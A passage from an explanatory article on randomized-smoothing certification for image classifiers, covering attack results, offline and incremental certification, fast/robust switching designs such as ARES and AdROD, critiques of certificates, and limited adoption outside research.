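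Random answers also make a successful attack harder to define, since the same image can fool the system on one call and not on the next. Maho and colleagues therefore let the attacker set a target success rate, such as fooling the system on 80% of calls. This lengthened the perturbations only slightly. By their formula, an 80% success rate against eleven votes requires a perturbation that reaches at least 0.31σ past the boundary of the ideal smoothed classifier.

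Raising the noise level σ from 0.05 to 0.15 also did not make the network noticeably harder to attack, and it increased the loss of accuracy from 3% to 12%. Against RayS, a network trained for σ = 0.25 did worse than the original, undefended network. These results contradict the usual advice for certificates, which is to make both n and σ large.

The successful perturbations were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii. Part of that gap comes from the attackers' limited access and their 2,000 queries, so it is weak evidence about an attacker who has a copy of the network.

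An attacker can also easily undo the advantage of few votes by submitting each image ten times and counting the answers, which recovers much of the precision of a vote ten times as large. This takes 20,000 queries instead of 2,000, so an online service can hinder the attack by limiting queries. Query limits don't protect a vehicle if the attacker can buy the same model and test images on it at home.

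## How can certification be separated from serving?

A system needs a label for every input within its latency budget, but it can compute certified radii later, on other hardware or for only some inputs. PREDICT and CERTIFY run independently, as long as both use the same base classifier and noise level. An operator can combine them in four ways:

| Arrangement | Passes before the answer | Inputs that get a radius | What the operator can prove |
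|---|---|---|---|
| Offline certification only | 11 or more | Test inputs, before deployment | How many typical inputs keep their correct label under any attack below a chosen length |
| Answer first, certificate later | 11 or more | Served inputs, seconds or minutes afterwards | The radius around a particular input, too late to change the answer |
| Fast default with escalation | Few, or many after a trigger | Inputs that set off the trigger | The radius for those inputs only |
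| Online certification | Up to 100,000 | Every input | The radius around each input before the system acts on it |

### Separate functions in public code

Cohen and colleagues released code that gives a smoothed classifier separate functions for prediction and certification, each with its own number of passes. In their ImageNet examples, prediction uses 1,000 passes and certification uses 100,000. The accompanying instructions give times of 1.5 seconds for a prediction and 150 seconds for a certificate, while the paper gives 110 seconds for the certificate.

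IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library for testing and defending models, has the same division. In its *art.estimators.certification.randomized_smoothing* module, prediction runs 32 passes by default and abstains on close votes unless the operator switches this off. Certification has no default number of passes, so the operator has to choose n for each call. With the test that Cohen and colleagues use and the module's default α of 0.001, a label needs at least 26 of the 32 votes to avoid abstention if there are only two candidates. At the default noise level of 0.1, even 100,000 unanimous passes certify a radius of about 0.38.

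Both programs set the noise level once, when the operator creates the classifier, so it is harder to accidentally certify at one level and serve at another.

### Certifying a test set before deployment

At the 2019 speed of 110 seconds per image, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes 1,528 GPU-hours, or about nine weeks on one GPU. A hundred GPUs could finish in 15 hours, because each image can be certified independently. Researchers usually certify a subset instead. The 500 images that Cohen and colleagues certified take about 15 hours on one GPU.

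A subset gives only an estimate. Cohen and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, and for 500 images the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 500) ≈ 0.044

The share among all such photographs therefore probably lies between 44.6% and 53.4%. Reducing the margin to two percentage points takes about 2,400 images and 73 GPU-hours, and one point takes 9,600 images and 293 GPU-hours. False certificates add little to this uncertainty because, at α = 0.001, CERTIFY issues on average at most one false certificate for every two such test runs.

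An operator comparing two networks should certify the same images with both. Suppose one network scores 49% and the other 46%. If each was tested on a different set of 500 images, the margin of error on the 3-point difference is about 6.2 points, too large to show which network is better. If both were tested on the same 500 images and their results differed on only 25, with 20 of those favouring the higher-scoring network, the margin falls to 1.9 points.

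Early stopping suits offline certification because only the average number of passes matters when nobody is waiting. Horváth and colleagues' fastest ImageNet setting averaged about 2,300 passes per image for an ensemble of three networks. At the 2019 speed, that ensemble could certify all 50,000 images at a fixed radius in about 107 GPU-hours.

The resulting percentage also gives a limited guarantee for attacked inputs. If an attacker starts from a photograph from the same source as the test images, there is a 49% chance that the smoothed classifier labels it correctly and keeps that label under every attack shorter than 0.5. In that case, PREDICT returns the correct label or abstains, except with its small failure probability.

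But this chance is an average over typical photographs, and the radius for any particular image may be zero. An attacker can also choose an original from the unprotected half. For example, someone who wants a vehicle to miss a stop sign will look for a faded or half-hidden one that the classifier barely recognises. The subset can also miss categories on which the classifier is weak. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so 500 images leave at least half of them untested.

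For vehicles, Seferis and colleagues propose certifying inputs sampled from the intended operating conditions and comparing the certified radii with preset acceptance criteria. They also expect new certificates whenever the network changes, so the computation must be repeated for each update.

### Re-certifying an updated network

Developers often make a trained network smaller or faster, for example by quantizing its weights or removing the smallest ones (pruning). Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, warn that such steps change the model, so earlier guarantees may no longer hold.

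The modified network still gives the same answers on most noisy copies. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, use this to avoid starting again:

1. While certifying the original network, save each test image's top label, the lower bound on p_A, the seeds that generated the noise and the label of every noisy copy.
2. After the update, regenerate some of the same noise from the seeds and run only the new network on those copies.
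3. Count the copies on which the two networks disagree, and compute a Clopper–Pearson upper bound ζ on the probability of disagreement.
4. Subtract this from the saved bound. The new radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A − ζ), where p_A stands for the saved lower bound.

The subtraction is safe because the top label can lose votes only on copies where the networks disagree. Each of the two bounds can fail with probability 0.001, so the new certificate fails with probability at most 0.002. The saved data take up less than 2 MB in the largest test.

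Estimating the disagreement takes fewer passes because a rare event is easier to measure precisely than a common one. In an example from Ugare and colleagues, estimating a probability to within half a percentage point takes 216,900 passes if the true value is 50%, but 41,500 if it is 5%. The disagreement is usually well below 5%. For 8-bit versions at σ = 1, its average upper bound was 0.9% with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

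The benefit depends on how evenly the votes are split between labels. The next table assumes σ = 0.5, an original certificate from 100,000 passes, and an updated network that disagrees with the original on 5 of 1,000 copies. In the first two rows, the updated network has the same vote shares as the original. In the last row, the original network gives every vote to the top label, so the updated network gives that label 995 of 1,000 votes. Both methods have a failure probability of 0.002.

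| Share of passes that agree | Original radius | Incremental, 1,000 passes | From scratch, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 1.91 | 1.07 | 1.08 |

When nearly all noisy samples receive the same label, subtracting even one or two percentage points from the saved bound removes a large part of the radius, and the incremental method loses its advantage. The program therefore switches to ordinary certification when the saved bound exceeds a threshold, which Ugare and colleagues set at 0.99 for CIFAR-10 and 0.995 for ImageNet.

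The largest reported speed-up was 4.1 times, on 500 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1, where certifying the 8-bit network to the same average radius took 0.71 hours instead of 2.91. On ImageNet the speed-up was only 1.2 to 1.3 times. Reaching an average radius of 0.875 took 22.5 hours instead of 27.8, and reaching 0.90 took 40.6 hours instead of 53.9.

More noise makes incremental certification more useful because fewer inputs have nearly unanimous votes. With 16-bit weights on ImageNet, the average speed-up rose from 1.2 times at σ = 0.5 to 2.0 times at σ = 2. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, heavy pruning (20% of the weights) made incremental certification slower than starting again, with a speed-up of 0.87 times. The paper's text gives 0.99 as the lowest speed-up for pruned networks, which contradicts its table.

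Ugare and colleagues expect developers to use the method to choose among many modified versions of a network. Developers who do this should also divide the failure probability for ζ among the candidates. If they test twenty versions on the same noise and keep the one with the fewest disagreements, its low count may be due to chance in that noise sample.

The method applies only to images with saved votes, so it cannot shorten certification for a new camera frame. The new network must also closely resemble the old one. Retraining can produce a network that disagrees with the old one on 10% of copies, which would limit the radius for the image in the second row of the table to 0.42.

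### Answering first and certifying afterwards

A service can return PREDICT's label immediately and queue the input for certification. The passes that produced the label also serve as CERTIFY's selection sample, so the background program only has to run new passes, count the votes for that label, and compute the bound. If the bound is too low, the served label stays uncertified.

Unlike a test-set average, this radius applies to the specific input the system received, but it arrives too late for decisions the system cannot reverse. A 1,000-TOPS vehicle chip would need an estimated 2.3 seconds for 100,000 passes through ResNet-50, even if it ran nothing else. At 50 km/h, the vehicle travels 32 metres in that time.

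An online service can often respond to a user immediately and delay any action with consequences until certification finishes. For example, it can accept an uploaded picture, show it only to the person who uploaded it, and publish it once the certificate arrives. A company can quarantine a downloaded file in the same way, provided that its scanner uses a form of smoothing suited to files.

The certification queue still has to keep up with incoming images. The 280-watt benchmark chip takes six seconds per certificate, so certifying every image at ten images a second would take 60 chips, while certifying a random 1% would take less than one. From that sample, the operator can estimate what share of current inputs reaches the required radius. A sudden drop in that share can point to a dirty lens, a new kind of input or an attack. Without verified labels for these inputs, the operator cannot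 measure certified accuracy.

A system can also compute the certificate from stored votes. Hadi Salman (2020) published research code that does this for commercial image-recognition services. The code can compute a label and a radius from logs of earlier requests, without sending new ones. But with only 100 logged votes, the radius cannot exceed about 1.5σ.

### A fast mode and a robust mode

Some designs for vehicles run an ordinary detector most of the time and switch to a slower, more robust one when they detect an attack. *ARES* (2025) describes such a system for object detection. The design borrows from mixed-criticality systems, in which one processor runs tasks of different importance and protects the most important when time is short. By default, ARES runs in a high-performance, low-security mode. A transition manager detects the start of an attack, switches to a certifiably robust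 detector and handles the tasks running during the switch.

ARES is relevant here for how it switches between modes. It defends against adversarial patches, such as stickers, rather than the small changes across the whole image that randomized smoothing covers.

In tests, ARES processed up to 8.9 times as many frames per second as the baseline. If that baseline runs the robust detector on every frame, the robust detector must take at least 8.9 times as long per frame as the fast one. The saving disappears during an attack, when the vehicle most needs an answer, so ARES includes a scheduling analysis that checks in advance whether all tasks will meet their deadlines. The share of randomly generated task sets that passed this check was 40.8% to 62.9% higher than with the baseline.

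*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports speeds for both modes of another patch defence. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for vehicles and robots, the ordinary detector processes 66.9 frames a second, or one every 15 ms. The defence generates ten varied detectors and combines their results, which lowers the rate to 5.4 frames a second, or one every 185 ms. A camera running at 15 frames a second allows only 67 ms per frame, so the defence takes nearly three times too long. Its robustness has been tested against attacks but not proved.

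In the on-demand version of AdROD, a simple tracker follows the objects that the ordinary detector finds, and the ensemble starts if one suddenly disappears. This works if the detector has already recognised a stop sign from a distance and then loses it as the patch takes effect. But if the patch hides the sign from the first frame, the tracker never follows it, so its absence can't start the ensemble. A patch that changes the sign's label but leaves its box in place might not trigger the ensemble either. Wu and colleagues also offer a continuous mode, which runs the ensemble on every frame and so saves no computation.

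In a switching system, even a perfect robust mode can't stop an attack that the trigger misses. If the trigger misses one attack in twenty, only the ordinary detector can catch those attacks. The share of missed attacks can grow once attackers know the trigger and design patches to avoid it. To certify the whole system, an operator would have to certify the trigger as well. Horváth and colleagues certified their selector, but the selector itself then needed all the noisy passes.

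False alarms add a lot of computation with randomized smoothing. Suppose a service runs 100 passes per input by default and 100,000 when the trigger fires. If the trigger fires on 1% of inputs, the average rises from 100 passes to about 1,100. An attacker may also set off the trigger deliberately.

A trigger for certification is harder to evade if it depends on the consequences of a decision instead of the appearance of the image. For example, a bank could certify its reading of every cheque for which the customer has typed an amount above $5,000. Changing the cheque's pixels then doesn't affect whether the bank certifies the reading. The bank also has seconds or minutes for the extra passes, unlike a vehicle approaching a sign.

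### Certifying every input before acting on it

Online certification requires the most computation, but it lets the operator draw conclusions about the original image without seeing it. If the received image has a certified radius of 0.63 and an attack moved the original by less than that, the original lies inside the certified region, because distance is the same in both directions. The original therefore has the same label as the received image. Sampled prediction doesn't allow this conclusion because PREDICT returns no radius.

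The guarantee of a surrogate such as RRISE does not extend to an attacker's image, so the system has to draw fresh votes.

In *Position*, Andrew Cullen and colleagues object that even a valid certificate is little evidence that the received image is safe. The certificate measures the distance to the nearest image with a different label, and attacked images can have certificates too. If an attacker moves a picture of a stop sign well into the region that the classifier labels "speed limit", CERTIFY can return "speed limit" with a large radius, which may be the distance back to the correct label.

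In an extreme example, a classifier ignores its input and returns one fixed label 75% of the time. At σ = 0.5, every image still gets a certified radius of about 0.34. Academic tests count a certificate only if the label is right, but a live system can't check this because it doesn't have the true labels.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that only the absence of a certificate gives reliable, actionable information. Attacked images may tend to have smaller certified radii because they often lie near a decision boundary, but no theorem supports using this to detect attacks. They also worry that operators who trust the word "guarantee" will neglect other defences.

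The objection is correct about the label and about detecting attacks, but it doesn't refute the argument from distance. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the label stays constant if the attack is within the certified radius. A radius of 0.63 therefore rules out an attack of length 0.5 as the cause of the label, but not an attack of length 2 or a classifier error unrelated to any attack.

Whether this helps depends on what limits the attacker. Someone who can alter the scene in front of a camera isn't restricted to small changes, and a sticker easily exceeds any radius that smoothing can certify. Even a faint change can exceed the radius if it covers the whole picture. On a 224 × 224 image, an attack that changes every value by a third of a brightness step has a length of 0.5. The certificate is more useful when the attacker must keep the picture almost identical to an original, for example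 to get a known banned image past a filter without visible damage. Attacks longer than the radius are still possible in that case, so the filter needs other checks as well.

### Use outside research

Certified robustness had not moved far beyond research by 2025. *Position* describes the field's projects as still at low technology readiness levels. Kumari and colleagues call scalability a significant barrier to wide adoption. Neither review names a product that uses randomized smoothing. A lot of later work builds on the code of Cohen and colleagues. When an index of open-source projects last copied that code, in March 2025, it had not changed since May 2019.

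Cullen and colleagues want researchers to build shared, audited software that companies could use. Their example is OpenDP, an open privacy software project that checks both its code and the proofs behind it. They also point to two risk management guides, the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST. Following either one involves monitoring and reassessing risks continuously, so a certificate issued once before deployment would be only part of that process. Cullen and colleagues suggest that for a small organisation, recording the certificates might be enough to satisfy an auditor. A service could do this even if the certificates arrive after the answers.
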